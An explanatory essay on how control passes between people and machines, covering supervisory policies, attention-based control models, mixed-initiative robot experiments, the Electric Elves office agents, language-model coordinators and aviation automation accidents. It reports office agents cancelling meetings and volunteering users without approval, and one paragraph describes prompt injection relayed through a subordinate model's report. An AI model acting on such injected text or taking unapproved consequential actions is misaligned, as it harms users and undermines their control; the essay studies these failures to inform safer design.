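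The machine also has to do something while the supervisor works through the first four steps, and leaving everything as it is can be dangerous. Sheridan and Nadler describe a chemical reactor in England whose computer was programmed to leave all the controls unchanged and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. A gearbox low-oil signal arrived just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer kept the water at its low rate, so the reactor overheated and its contents escaped through the relief valve, even though every component had worked as specified. A designer therefore has to choose a safe interim action for each stage of the work.

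### A person, a program or a policy in the role

A human meta-supervisor, such as a shift manager or a second operator, can ask why the first operator is holding the stick and recognise a good reason that nobody anticipated. But this takes seconds or minutes, and she may lose attention during long periods when nothing goes wrong, just as the person she supervises may.

A program can compare the conflicting goals many times a second, but it can only consider goals that its designers have described to it. A written policy makes the choice in advance. The simplest kind is a fixed order of priority. Another example is the rule that pilots follow their collision-avoidance system when it contradicts an air traffic controller.

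| | Person | Program | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds to minutes | Usually a fraction of a second | Almost none, if everyone has learned the rule |
| Goals it can take into account | Some that nobody wrote down | Those in its model | Those its authors foresaw |
| Typical failure | Distraction or overload | A wrong estimate or wrong weights | A gap, or two rules that contradict each other |
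| Check before use | Exercises in a simulator | Simulation and analysis | Reading, and a search for contradictions |

Software can also enforce a policy. KAoS, a system that Jeffrey Bradshaw, Andrzej Uszok and their colleagues developed at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, uses two kinds of rule. An *authorization* permits or forbids an action, and an *obligation* requires an action or waives the requirement. Each rule specifies whom it covers and under what conditions. When a program tries to act, a separate component checks the action against the rules in force and can block it. The program doesn't have to contain the rules, so the same policy can cover robots from different manufacturers.

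In the damaged wall example, one rule might forbid the robot to go within 50 centimetres of any wall, while another permits the operator to command any movement during an inspection. The rules conflict whenever she needs to inspect a wall from within 50 centimetres. KAoS can compare rules when somebody adds them, so it can detect this conflict before the robot leaves the base. The people in charge then have time to discuss it and give one rule precedence.

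Such a check can show that the rules are consistent, but not that they are good. It would pass a policy that let the operator drive into the wall if no other rule forbade it. It also cannot reveal a danger that no rule mentions, such as loose masonry.

### When to take control from an inattentive operator

A program in the role can start from a very small model. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator in control succeeds with probability 0.95 if she is attentive and 0.5 if she is not, while the robot on its own succeeds with probability 0.8. Let b be the supervisor's *belief* that she is attentive, expressed as a probability. If she has control, the chance of success is

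0.95b + 0.5(1 − b) = 0.5 + 0.45b

This equals 0.8 when b is 0.3/0.45, or about 0.67. She should have control above that value, and the robot should have it below. The break-even point is higher than one half because leaving an inattentive operator in control loses 0.3 compared with giving the robot control, while taking control from an attentive one loses only 0.15.

If b wavered around 0.67, this rule would pass control back and forth. Each change has a cost, since whoever takes over needs time to catch up. With a switching cost of 0.05, the supervisor should take control from the operator only if

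0.8 − 0.05 > 0.5 + 0.45b

which means b is below about 0.56. It should give control back only if

0.5 + 0.45b − 0.05 > 0.8

which means b is above about 0.78. Between 0.56 and 0.78, control stays with whoever has it. A household thermostat uses a similar band to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

The supervisor gets b from evidence such as the operator's gaze. Suppose an eye tracker finds her looking away from the video in 30 percent of readings when she is attentive and in 50 percent when she is not. Each "away" reading then multiplies the odds that she is attentive by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, and each "looking" reading multiplies them by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. If she has control at first and b is 0.70, a series of readings might go like this:

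| Reading | Belief b | In control, no switching cost | In control, switching cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | Operator | Operator |
| Away | 0.58 | Robot | Operator |
| Away | 0.46 | Robot | Robot |
| Looking | 0.54 | Robot | Robot |
| Looking | 0.62 | Robot | Robot |
| Looking | 0.70 | Operator | Robot |
| Looking | 0.76 | Operator | Robot |
| Looking | 0.82 | Operator | Operator |

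With the switching cost, the operator keeps control after one glance away, but if she loses it, she needs five good readings instead of three to get it back. The table assumes that her attention stays constant and that each reading is independent of the last. Two readings a tenth of a second apart carry nearly the same information, so a supervisor that counted them as separate evidence would become far too confident.

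The width of the band depends on how long the new arrangement will last. If one change of control covers ten similar tasks, the switching penalty per task is only 0.005, and the band shrinks to between 0.66 and 0.68. A supervisor that considers only the next task will therefore switch too rarely.

The robot's ability also matters. If dust on the lens reduces its chance of success from 0.8 to 0.6, the break-even belief falls to 0.22. A supervisor that monitored only the operator would still assume 0.8, so at a belief of 0.5 it would take control from an operator with a 72.5 percent chance of success and give it to a robot with a 60 percent chance.

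### Supervisors that model the human and the robot together

Researchers at ISAE have built supervisors that work this way but use a much fuller model. Chanel and colleagues argue that roles should depend on each party's current capabilities as well as its skills, since a skilled operator may be tired or under pressure. They cite a US armed forces report on drone operations in which human factors played a part in 21 to 68 percent of the cases studied, depending on the aircraft. That range suggests the machine's design affects how often people fail, so replacing the operator is only one possible remedy.

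Their supervisor treats the operator, the robots and the mission as one *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action chosen. "Partially observable" means that the supervisor has to infer some of the state, such as the operator's attention, from indirect signs. To build the model, the designer supplies the possible states, actions and observations, an initial belief, and three sets of numbers:

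- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a takes the system from state s to state s′
- O(o, a, s′), the probability of observation o if the system is then in s′
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s

After each action and observation, the supervisor revises its belief in every state by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(o, a, s′) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / p(o | a, b)

The sum runs over all the states s the system might have been in. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new beliefs add up to one. The eye-tracker table is a special case with two states, attentive and inattentive, that never change into each other.

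The supervisor then follows the plan with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. Because it looks ahead, it may choose an action with no immediate benefit, such as an alert that should make the operator attentive again in time for a harder task. Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation, which Chanel and colleagues reduce by separating what the supervisor can observe directly, such as the robot's mode, from what it has to infer.

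Chanel and colleagues describe a 2016 test of such a supervisor by Gateau and colleagues, in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Robots looked for targets and could ask the operator to identify them, while the operator also had to memorise and report a series of digits. Volunteers did worse when they performed both tasks together than when they did each alone. The system used an eye tracker to estimate whether the operator was available, based on which part of the screen she was looking at. The supervisor then either sent her a request or had the robots identify the target themselves, with a greater risk of error.

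Operators did better at the memory task under this supervisor than under one without gaze data. Chanel and colleagues report that the rescue mission did not suffer, based on average expected rewards of the same order of magnitude in both conditions. This is a loose standard, since one average could be several times the other and still meet it.

The model's inputs were also rough. The time an operator takes to answer a request came from an earlier study, and the accuracy figures for both the operator and the robots were made up. The reward did not include the memory task, and operators improved at it only because the supervisor left them alone when they seemed busy. If interrupting them had earned slightly more reward, the same program would have interrupted them more, even if they remembered fewer digits as a result.

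A second model deals more directly with the problem of the ISAE robot. Its hidden state is whether the operator has *attentional tunnelling*, which means concentrating so hard on one task that she misses changes elsewhere. A classifier estimates this from her eye movements and heart activity. The designers set the observation probabilities O from the classifier's record of right and wrong answers, so the supervisor can allow for its mistakes. The supervisor's actions include sending the robot to search or return to base, attracting the operator's attention, and launching a countermeasure against the tunnelling. It can direct the robot's mission only in autonomous mode, so while the operator is driving, it has to influence her instead.

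A supervisor can allow for a classifier's mistakes only if those mistakes stay the same. Chanel and colleagues acknowledge that the signs of mental state usually vary between operators, tasks and even sessions with the same operator. A supervisor tuned on rested volunteers may therefore misjudge an exhausted rescuer's state with the same confidence.

### The Autonomous Manager

Mobility Engineering Tech's *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* describes an "Autonomous Manager" that divides work between surveillance analysts and software. Mary Frame and Alan Boydstun of the Wright State Research Institute developed it for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. An analyst may have to follow several video feeds while transcribing speech and copying messages to different places, and software can take over some of this work. The manager reassigns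 tasks in either direction based on how well they are going and on physiological signs of the analyst's workload.

The manager can also split a task between the analyst and the software, whereas in the attention model one party had to have full control. If the analyst is beginning to tire, the manager could give the transcription to the software and let her judge what the video shows.

The developers tested the manager's decision logic in simulation because they could explore far more cases that way than with human subjects. The scenarios included highly variable performance, and Mobility Engineering Tech reports that the approach may continue to help in noisy or chaotic conditions, but it gives no figures for the improvement. Because a simulated analyst tires exactly as programmed, the tests can reveal errors in the manager's logic but not whether the physiological signs track a real analyst's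 workload, or whether she will work well with a manager that keeps changing her tasks.

These results may also not apply to conflicts, because the manager never has to choose between parties who want different results. The analyst and the software are both there to get the video analysed, so the manager only has to find out which of them can do a task better at the moment, and it can measure its success by a standard they share.

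### Whose score the supervisor uses

The attention model rests on the same assumption, that the operator's 0.95 and the robot's 0.8 measure the same kind of success. Suppose the 0.95 is her chance of judging the crack's depth correctly, while the 0.8 is the robot's chance of finishing without a collision. If the robot would judge the depth correctly only 30 percent of the time, then by her standard the 0.67 threshold no longer applies, and she should keep control even when she is inattentive, because her 0.5 is still better than the robot's 0.3.

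Sheridan and colleagues raised this problem for the American air traffic plans. They wrote that the parties in a flexible system must value outcomes similarly, and that these valuations must stay consistent as operations change, for collision alerts and schedules alike. When the parties' values differ, someone has to decide how much weight each party's values get.

Suppose the ISAE robot's battery is low, and the supervisor has to choose between letting the operator finish the message and sending the robot home. If she continues, she will read the message with probability 0.9, and the robot will get back with probability 0.7. If it leaves now, nobody reads the message, but the robot gets back with probability 0.99. With a weight of w on the message and 1 − w on the robot, the scores are:

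Finish reading: 0.9w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 + 0.2w

Go home: 0.99(1 − w) = 0.99 − 0.99w

The supervisor lets her finish if w is more than about 0.24. If a better battery gauge then shows that the chance of getting back after reading is only 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.35. The better information changes the decision only if w is between 0.24 and 0.35. If w is 0.1, the supervisor sends the robot home in both cases, and if w is 0.5, it lets her finish in both. A faster or more sophisticated algorithm would make the same choices if it used the same weights.

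The units of the ratings may also act as weights. If the operator rates outcomes from 0 to 100 and the program rates them from 0 to 1, a supervisor that adds the ratings will almost always choose the outcome the operator prefers. Putting both ratings on the same scale corrects this but leaves the moral question of how much a message is worth compared with a robot. Adding up ratings may also tempt the parties to exaggerate. An airline that learned how an air traffic supervisor added up scores would have a reason to call every flight urgent.

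### Objections to adding another decider

A meta-supervisor can make bad decisions, so it needs supervision too, but a second supervisor above it would raise the same problem. Designers can stop this regress by limiting what the supervisor may do. For example, they might let it choose between the operator's command and the program's but never issue its own, and keep a separate halt signal outside its control. People can approve these limits before the robot is used and review a log of the supervisor's decisions afterwards.

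This still leaves open whether the operator is allowed to overrule the supervisor. If she is, the same conflict over control can recur, with the operator retaking control from the supervisor instead of from the avoidance program. If she isn't, the supervisor's decisions are final, and she may have to answer for them.

A partial solution is to treat her objection as evidence that she is attentive. Suppose an attentive operator would press a "keep control" button in 40 percent of disputes and an inattentive one in only 5 percent. Pressing it would then multiply the odds that she is attentive by 8. In the eye-tracker example, that would raise the belief from 0.46 to 0.87 and return control to her at once. Pressing the button has to require some understanding of the situation, perhaps by asking her to confirm the remaining charge. Pulling on the joystick would be poor evidence, because the nine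 operators in the ISAE experiment kept doing so without having understood any of the alerts.

The supervisor may also lack some of the goals. An operator may share the mission plan's goals with the program but also pursue others that nobody entered. If she keeps the robot by a wall because she thinks she heard a voice behind it, the supervisor will detect only a low battery and an operator who refuses to leave, and gaze data won't reveal the voice. The supervisor could ask her for a reason if there is time and she is able to answer. Otherwise, its designers should restrict it to conflicts in which they can list nearly everything at stake. A robot about to run out of power in a corridor is a better candidate than one at the scene of a rescue.

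Another difficulty is delay. Sheridan and colleagues describe simulations of aircraft separation in which control could become unstable if it was continuous and a supervisory loop contained a delay or held an old value between updates. They expected such delays, because people need time to assess a situation. The problem can be much larger in traffic flow, where measuring aircraft upstream to control the flow at an airport can put 20 minutes into the loop. Predicting the flow helps, but any error in the prediction acts like a further delay. (How much delay a system can tolerate is a matter for calculation and testing.)

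A designer can avoid much of this by having the supervisor choose who steers without handling the steering commands itself. Every few seconds it decides who has control, and that party's commands go straight to the wheels. The commands arrive without extra delay, but the choice of who gives them may be a few seconds out of date. That lag is acceptable for a robot moving at walking pace but may not be for an aircraft near the ground.

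Finally, everything now depends on one element. In the attention model, suppose the operator is attentive 70 percent of the time, and ignore switching costs. If she always has control, the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815. If a supervisor judges her attention correctly 80 percent of the time and assigns control accordingly, the chance is

0.7(0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.3(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.866

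The supervisor therefore adds about 5 percentage points to the success rate. If a breakdown leaves nobody in control and the mission fails, breakdowns in about 6 percent of missions cancel that benefit. If a breakdown instead leaves the operator in control, that mission's chance of success falls by only the extra 5 points. So who has control after a breakdown can matter more than the supervisor's skill. In a system that already succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, a supervisor can add at most 0.1 points, and even rare breakdowns could make it harmful.

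A supervisor that keeps running with bad estimates is harder to detect than one that breaks down. The supervisor discussed here does worse than having no supervisor if it judges the operator's attention correctly less than about 54 percent of the time. A supervisor that runs inside the robot's software and uses the robot's sensors will also tend to fail at the same moments as the robot.

### Coordinators in language-model systems

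Some developers of language-model systems put one model in charge of several others. This coordinator divides a job into parts, gives each part to another model, and combines the answers. Like a meta-supervisor, it receives reports from all the other models and selects which to accept.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several multi-agent arrangements across 180 configurations, with the same tools and limits on text processed. On financial analysis, which agents can divide and do in parallel, a central coordinator improved performance by 80.9 percent over a single agent. On web browsing, the coordinator improved performance by only 0.2 percent, while agents that communicated directly with each other improved it by 9.2 percent. On tasks where each step depended on the one before, every multi-agent arrangement did 39 to 70 percent worse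 than a single agent.

These results give some support to the objection that a coordinator adds overhead. A coordinator uses part of a limited budget on instructions and reports, which is wasted if the work cannot be divided. The study also found that agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, while those under a coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. The coordinator seems to have caught many mistakes, though far from all, before they reached the final answer.

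A coordinator can also pick up new errors from the models below it, because it receives their reports as text. These reports resemble tool outputs, and in McCauley and colleagues' deliberately hard tests, models often followed an instruction in a tool's output instead of the user's. If a subordinate model reads a web page containing a hidden instruction, its report could plausibly pass that instruction on and redirect the coordinator. As with forbidden tool calls, ordinary software outside the models can block payments or deletions that the user has not approved.

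The agents in Kim and colleagues' study worked together on the same task, so the gains and losses measure coordination between partners. A developer might instead tell one agent to minimise the cost of a trip and another to minimise the travel time. If the coordinating model's instructions do not say how much an hour is worth, it will have to weigh cost against time in a way that nobody chose, and it may weigh them differently the next time.

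## How control passes between a person and a machine during the work

Without a meta-supervisor, the person and the program have to pass control directly to each other. Even if the operator has final authority, the designer still has to specify how she takes control, when the program may take it from her, and what happens if she doesn't reply.

### Five handover rules

The simplest rule is *immediate seizure*, in which either party can take control at any moment. It suits emergencies because there is no delay. But it may interrupt the other party halfway through a manoeuvre, and that party can immediately take control back.

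Under a *consent* rule, control changes only if the other party agrees. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) cites such a scheme, which Owan and colleagues made for manufacturing in confined spaces. Consent prevents surprises, but a distracted operator cannot give it, so the program cannot take over when she most needs it to.

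With a *veto period*, control changes after a fixed time unless the other party objects. A distracted operator may not object in time, and the machine keeps moving in the meantime. At 0.4 metres per second, a robot travels two metres during a five-second veto period, so it could hit an obstacle one metre away.

The parties can also *negotiate*, with each side conceding more as time passes. Rothfuß, Chiou and colleagues applied this idea to robots that a person and a program both drive, which means the operator has to bargain while she drives. In an invented example, the operator asks to keep control for 60 more seconds and the program offers 10. If her demand falls by 5 seconds for every second of negotiation and the program's offer rises by 5, they agree after 5 seconds that she keeps control for 35 more. If her demand falls by 8 and the offer rises by only 2, they also agree after 5 seconds,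 but she gets only 20. The side that concedes more slowly gets more, so whoever sets the program's rate of concession influences the outcome.

Under *shared force*, the operator and the program both push on the same joystick or wheel. The operator can feel when the program is steering in a different direction, and neither has to take over completely. The drawbacks are physical effort and the risk of a compromise that suits neither. De Jonge and colleagues reduced such conflicts by adjusting the program's target path after each trial.

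The rules differ most when one party does not respond:

| Rule | What happens if the other party does not respond |
|---|---|
| Immediate seizure | Control changes at once |
| Consent | Control stays where it is |
| Veto period | Control changes when the period ends |
| Negotiation | The outcome depends on the default |
| Shared force | Whoever is still pushing steers |

A designer can set different rules for the operator taking control from the program and for the program taking control from the operator. The operator should be able to take control of the wheels immediately, because if she needed the program's consent, a crashed program would keep control. The designer could require the program to give her time to veto before it takes control from her, if the machine can travel safely for that long.

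### Robots that could take the wheels

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested immediate seizure of control by either the operator or a program. The operator could drive a robot by joypad or click on a destination and let the robot drive there. Under *human-initiative* control, only the operator could switch between these modes, by pressing a button. Under mixed-initiative control, the program could also switch modes, and each party could reverse the other's switch.

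The program compared the robot's speed with an ideal. A path planner received the destination and a map without unexpected obstacles, and calculated how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The program subtracted the actual speed from the ideal speed to get an error e, which it then smoothed:

E(new) = 0.06e + 0.94E(old)

Smoothing keeps brief pauses from triggering a switch. The error could be at most 0.1 metres per second, when the robot was making no progress. If the robot stands still and the smoothed error, E, starts at zero, E reaches only 0.027 after five readings and passes 0.07 on the twentieth.

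Chiou and colleagues chose the smoothing factor and the threshold of 0.07 by replaying earlier trials to find the values that best matched when operators had switched modes. In a pilot test, a program that switched modes whenever E passed the threshold switched far too often. The final version replaced the single cutoff with overlapping ranges for small, medium and large errors. When the error was large, it switched out of whichever mode the robot was in. It did not switch if the robot was reversing, since a driver who reverses is probably trying to get out of a tight spot.

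In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. In one part of the route, artificial noise disrupted the robot's laser sensor and made autonomous driving worse. In another, the operator had to compare pairs of rotated shapes on ten cards, which made manual driving worse. Participants took 374 seconds on average under mixed-initiative control and 419 under human-initiative control. They also rated their workload lower under mixed-initiative control, at 33 compared with 44 on a standard questionnaire.

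These figures probably overstate the program's benefit. Participants had done the human-initiative trials seven months earlier, so they had more practice when they drove with the program. The program also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative trial, and for four participants it made none. Somewhat better evidence for the program comes from the trials in which only it could switch modes, which participants finished in 392 seconds with about three switches. This suggests the program switched modes at reasonably good times, although practice could explain part of that result too.

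The second experiment used a real robot in a university building. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in an earlier experiment, used it to search three areas for victims and hazard signs. A toy meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. After each area, the operator sketched the findings and the robot's route on a floor plan. A box that was not on the map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and one office had a weak wireless signal. Each person drove the robot under three conditions, in varying order.

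Participants finished in 328 seconds under human-initiative control, 350 under mixed-initiative control and 366 with the joypad alone. Only the difference between human-initiative control and the joypad alone was statistically significant. The program no longer made people faster. Varying the order had removed the advantage it gained from practice, but the task had also changed, and Chiou and colleagues attribute the result mainly to conflict for control.

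### Why operators took the wheels back

Operators were told to stop the robot in the middle of each search area, and the program treated that spot as the goal. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read its letters or get better light on it. The program measured a loss of progress and switched to autonomous driving. The operators had not finished, so they switched back. The same thing happened to operators who were struggling to get past the box.

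The design assumed that the operator would accept a handover and that whoever received control could correct the problem. Both assumptions were false at the hazard sign, because the operator wanted to keep driving and the robot's autonomous mode could only return to a goal she had dropped. The experiment with the ISAE robot had the reverse problem, since the operators there did not know the program's goal.

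The program's error measure could not distinguish inspection from neglect, because a robot makes no progress towards its goal whether the operator is studying a sign or has turned to her floor plan. Switching to autonomous driving helps while she is looking at the plan but gets in the way while she is studying the sign. A delay would not have been enough to tell the two situations apart. The program already waited a couple of seconds after every switch before it could make another, and the conflicts continued.

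The number of switches fits this explanation. Operators switched modes about 9.1 times per trial under human-initiative control and about 11.7 times under mixed-initiative control, where the program made another 3.4 switches. The operators' increase was presumably in part because they were taking back control from the program. Participants also took longer when the program switched more often, but this is weaker evidence. The program was meant to step in when progress was slow, so slow driving may have caused the switches.

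### A program that checks what the operator is doing

Panagopoulos and colleagues, whose group includes Chiou and Stolkin, tried to reduce these conflicts by giving the program more information. A webcam tracked the operator's head to estimate whether she was attending to the screen. Another component estimated her destination from the robot's distance and angle to each place she might be heading for. The new controller, *HierEMICS*, applies its rules in order of how critical they are, in substance as follows:

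1. If the operator is looking away and the robot is driving itself, leave it in that mode.
2. If she is looking away during manual driving, switch to autonomous driving, unless the robot is standing still while she explores something of interest.
3. If she is exploring during manual driving, do not switch.
4. Otherwise, use the earlier rules about speed and reversing.

The third rule covers the operator at the hazard sign. Her speed error is still large, but the controller no longer acts on it.

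Thirteen people drove a simulated robot around a disaster site with five points to inspect, once with each controller. The averages per trial were:

| | Earlier controller | HierEMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts noted by experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Switches by the program | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| Switches by either party | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Collisions | 1.2 | 0.2 |
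| Completion time (seconds) | 283 | 272 |

Panagopoulos and colleagues report that every difference except the one in completion time was statistically significant. (They print p = 0.23 for collisions, which would not be significant, but their test statistic implies about 0.023, so a zero is probably missing.) Ten of the 13 participants avoided collisions with the new controller, compared with five with the old one. Those who crashed with the old one mostly blamed the conflict, because the program kept taking control while they were steering around obstacles.

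This is fairly good evidence that information about the operator's intentions reduces conflict, since experimenters and participants counted the conflicts separately and reached similar figures. However, about half the conflicts remained. The study had no human-initiative condition, so it does not show that HierEMICS is better than leaving all the switching to the operator. Because the controller chooses from a list of possible destinations, it would probably misjudge an operator who turned aside for something not on the list.

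### What trust and practice change

Operators may yield control more readily once they know a program well. In Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, 20 people each drove the same simulated course five times. Ten of them used human-initiative control and ten used mixed-initiative control. After each trial they rated their agreement with six statements from 1 to 5. Between the first and last trials, the mixed-initiative group's trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 and their trust in themselves from 3.75 to 4.5. Their rating of how well they and the robot understood each other's intentions rose from 4.15 to 4.8. The human-initiative group's ratings also rose, but not significantly.

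In the mixed-initiative group, people who reported better shared understanding switched modes less often and finished sooner. Understanding the program may have helped them avoid needless switches, or driving well may have made people feel that they understood it. With ten people in each group, the study cannot separate these explanations. High trust in the program also doesn't show that it is trustworthy.

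*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019) reports driving performance from the same experiment. Over the five trials, average completion time fell from 291.5 to 281.6 seconds in the mixed-initiative group and from 290.8 to 280.1 seconds in the human-initiative group. Practice made both groups faster, but the program's initiative made no difference. An experimenter who was an expert with the robot took only 272 or 273 seconds. Participants were still slower than that after 20 to 25 minutes of training and five trials, so short experiments like these are weak evidence of how an experienced rescuer would perform.

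Mixed-initiative control was 44 seconds faster than human-initiative control in the first comparison, where practice favoured it. It was 22 seconds slower in the real building and equally fast in the last comparison. The better argument for it is that a program can act when the operator can't, for example because she is overwhelmed or the radio link has failed. None of these experiments tested a lost link or an incapacitated operator.

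### The office assistants that stopped waiting

A robot's operator is usually at her controls, but a software office assistant may need an answer from somebody who is driving or in another meeting. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, a system that researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute used for more than six months. Each user had a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. It reached people through their computers, mobile phones and handheld devices.

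The first version learned two sets of rules from each user's choices. One set selected an action, and the other determined whether Friday should take it without asking. If Friday asked, it waited indefinitely, so colleagues arrived at meetings and wasted their time waiting for a response that never came. The developers then set a limit. If the user did not reply within five minutes, Friday acted by itself. The result was a series of failures:

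- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly following a learned rule that took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, again after the time limit had passed.

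The limit prevented endless waiting by returning the decision to the agent. But the agent had already judged that the user should make that decision, and the user's silence had not made the agent any better at deciding.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that the agent follows until somebody decides. A step can pass the decision to a person or an agent, or it can change the arrangements to gain time. If H is the human and A is the agent, H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then decide". D stands for a delay, so HDA means "ask, postpone the meeting if there is no answer, and decide only if there is still no answer". The strategy can also include a colleague who is able to decide. Because control can return to the agent, the agent can ask the person who knows best even if that person is often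 unavailable.

Planning the sequence in advance also prevents repeated postponements. Suppose a meeting's participants lose 4 points each time it is rescheduled, however long the delay. They would lose 200 points from fifty five-minute delays but only 4 from a single delay of 250 minutes.

### How long to wait for an answer

The agent can calculate how long to wait by comparing what an answer would be worth with the cost of delay. If it asks the human and decides by itself after T minutes, the expected value is

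EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t)[Q_H − W(t)] dt + (1 − F(T))[Q_A − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of a reply at minute t, and F(T) is the chance of a reply by minute T. Q_H and Q_A are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the total loss from waiting until t. The first part covers cases where the human answers in time, and the second covers those where the agent has to decide.

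If replies arrive at a steady rate λ, setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives

λ(Q_H − Q_A) = W′(T)

An agent waiting for a human's decision should keep waiting while another minute is expected to gain more than it loses. Suppose replies arrive at a rate of 0.5 a minute, the human's decision is worth 10 points more than the agent's, and waiting loses t points a minute at minute t. Another minute's wait has an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 = 5 points and loses t, so the agent should wait 5 minutes and then decide if no reply has come.

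By then the wait has lost 12.5 points, more than the 10 points a human decision would add. Asking was still the right choice, because 92 percent of replies arrive within the five minutes and most come much sooner. On average, asking and waiting up to five minutes gains about 6.3 points more than deciding at once.

Electric Elves' five-minute limit would suit this decision but not most others. If the human's advantage were only 2 points, as it might be for a lunch order, the agent should wait one minute.

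The calculation also assumes that the person will reply eventually. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that she has left her phone at home. Each minute of silence makes it more likely that she won't answer. After about 2.2 minutes without a reply, the chance that she can reply has fallen from 70 to 44 percent, and waiting another minute gains only 0.5 × 0.44 × 10 = 2.2 points. The agent should stop waiting then, less than halfway through the original five minutes.

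The later version of Friday used a planning method that weighs such drawbacks over sequences of steps. It made many thousands of decisions about when to act and when to ask, and Scerri and colleagues judged them consistently sensible. They built the system and used it themselves, so this is not an independent assessment. Users sometimes wanted more control, and the developers let them set constraints that forbade Friday to take certain actions or required it to hand certain decisions to a person.

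### Asking, acting and stopping in current software agents

Personal assistants built on language models, with access to a user's calendar, email and other services, now face the same choices as Friday. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) write that such an agent has to decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control. For example, it might reschedule a routine appointment without approval but should not assume it may cancel an important meeting. They recommend applying transfer-of-control strategies to these decisions, taking into account whether an action is reversible, what the agent is permitted to do and whether the user is available. Their survey proposes directions for research and does not test such an agent.

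A simple rule for asking permission compares the harm that asking would prevent with the harm of interrupting the user. Suppose the assistant is wrong 4 percent of the time, an interruption does 1 point of harm, and the user catches 90 percent of the mistakes she is asked about. If wrongly moving an appointment does 5 points of harm, asking prevents 0.04 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.18 points on average, so the assistant should act without asking. If wrongly cancelling a meeting does 200 points of harm, asking prevents 7.2 points on average, so the assistant should ask.

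The estimate of the user's attention is the least reliable figure in this calculation. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests burden people, and that referring a decision to someone who lacks the time, context or expertise to make it achieves little. If the user approves requests out of habit and catches only 10 percent of mistakes, asking about the cancellation prevents just 0.8 points of harm, which is less than the harm done by the interruption. An assistant that asks about every appointment can therefore make its requests about important meetings useless. A designer can prevent this by removing trivial requests and stating in each remaining one what will happen and whether the user can undo it.

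A user can also let a machine take a certain kind of action alone, within limits. For example, a user might let an assistant move any internal meeting by up to a day but never cancel one. Mirsky and colleagues want users to be able to set such boundaries without specifying every action, and add that a machine with greater autonomy should still respect the limits a user has chosen.

Interrupting a software agent differs from taking over a robot's joystick, because stopping the agent may leave a task half done. Suppose an assistant is moving a meeting from Monday to Tuesday and has emailed three of the five participants when the user presses "stop". If the assistant just stops, three people expect to meet on Tuesday and two on Monday. The user has control of the calendar again but may not know about the emails.

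To return control properly, the assistant has to report what it has done and what it has promised to whom. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the software coordinating an agent record responsibilities and outstanding commitments as well as progress through the task. The designer has to decide for each kind of action whether an interruption should halt it, let it finish or reverse it. In the meeting example, the assistant could immediately stop sending emails and offer the user two buttons, one to tell the other two participants about Tuesday and one to tell the first three that the meeting is still on Monday.

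## Accidents in which pilots and automation steered against each other

When a pilot switches off an autopilot, the aircraft's horizontal stabilizer stays at the angle the autopilot last set. This contributed to the crash of an airliner at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software repeatedly pushed their noses down while the pilots tried to raise them.

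In all three aircraft, the pilots and the automation moved different parts of the tail. The *elevators* are hinged surfaces that the pilot moves by pushing or pulling the control column. They are attached to the *tailplane*, or horizontal stabilizer, a larger surface that can tilt as a whole. Pilots normally tilt it, which they call *trimming*, to relieve a steady force on the column. The tailplane moves slowly, but it is large enough to overpower the elevators.

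### Nagoya, 26 April 1994

China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei with 271 people on board, was approaching Nagoya after dark in good visibility. The first officer was flying by hand while the captain monitored him. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) draws on the flight-data and voice recorders and gives times in UTC, nine hours behind Japanese time.

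At 11:14:05, at about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever. This lever selects a *go-around*, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. It sits below the thrust lever's knob and moves the same way as the fingers of a hand gripping the knob. Engine power rose and the aircraft levelled off. The captain saw what had happened and told the first officer to "disengage it", but go-around mode stayed on.

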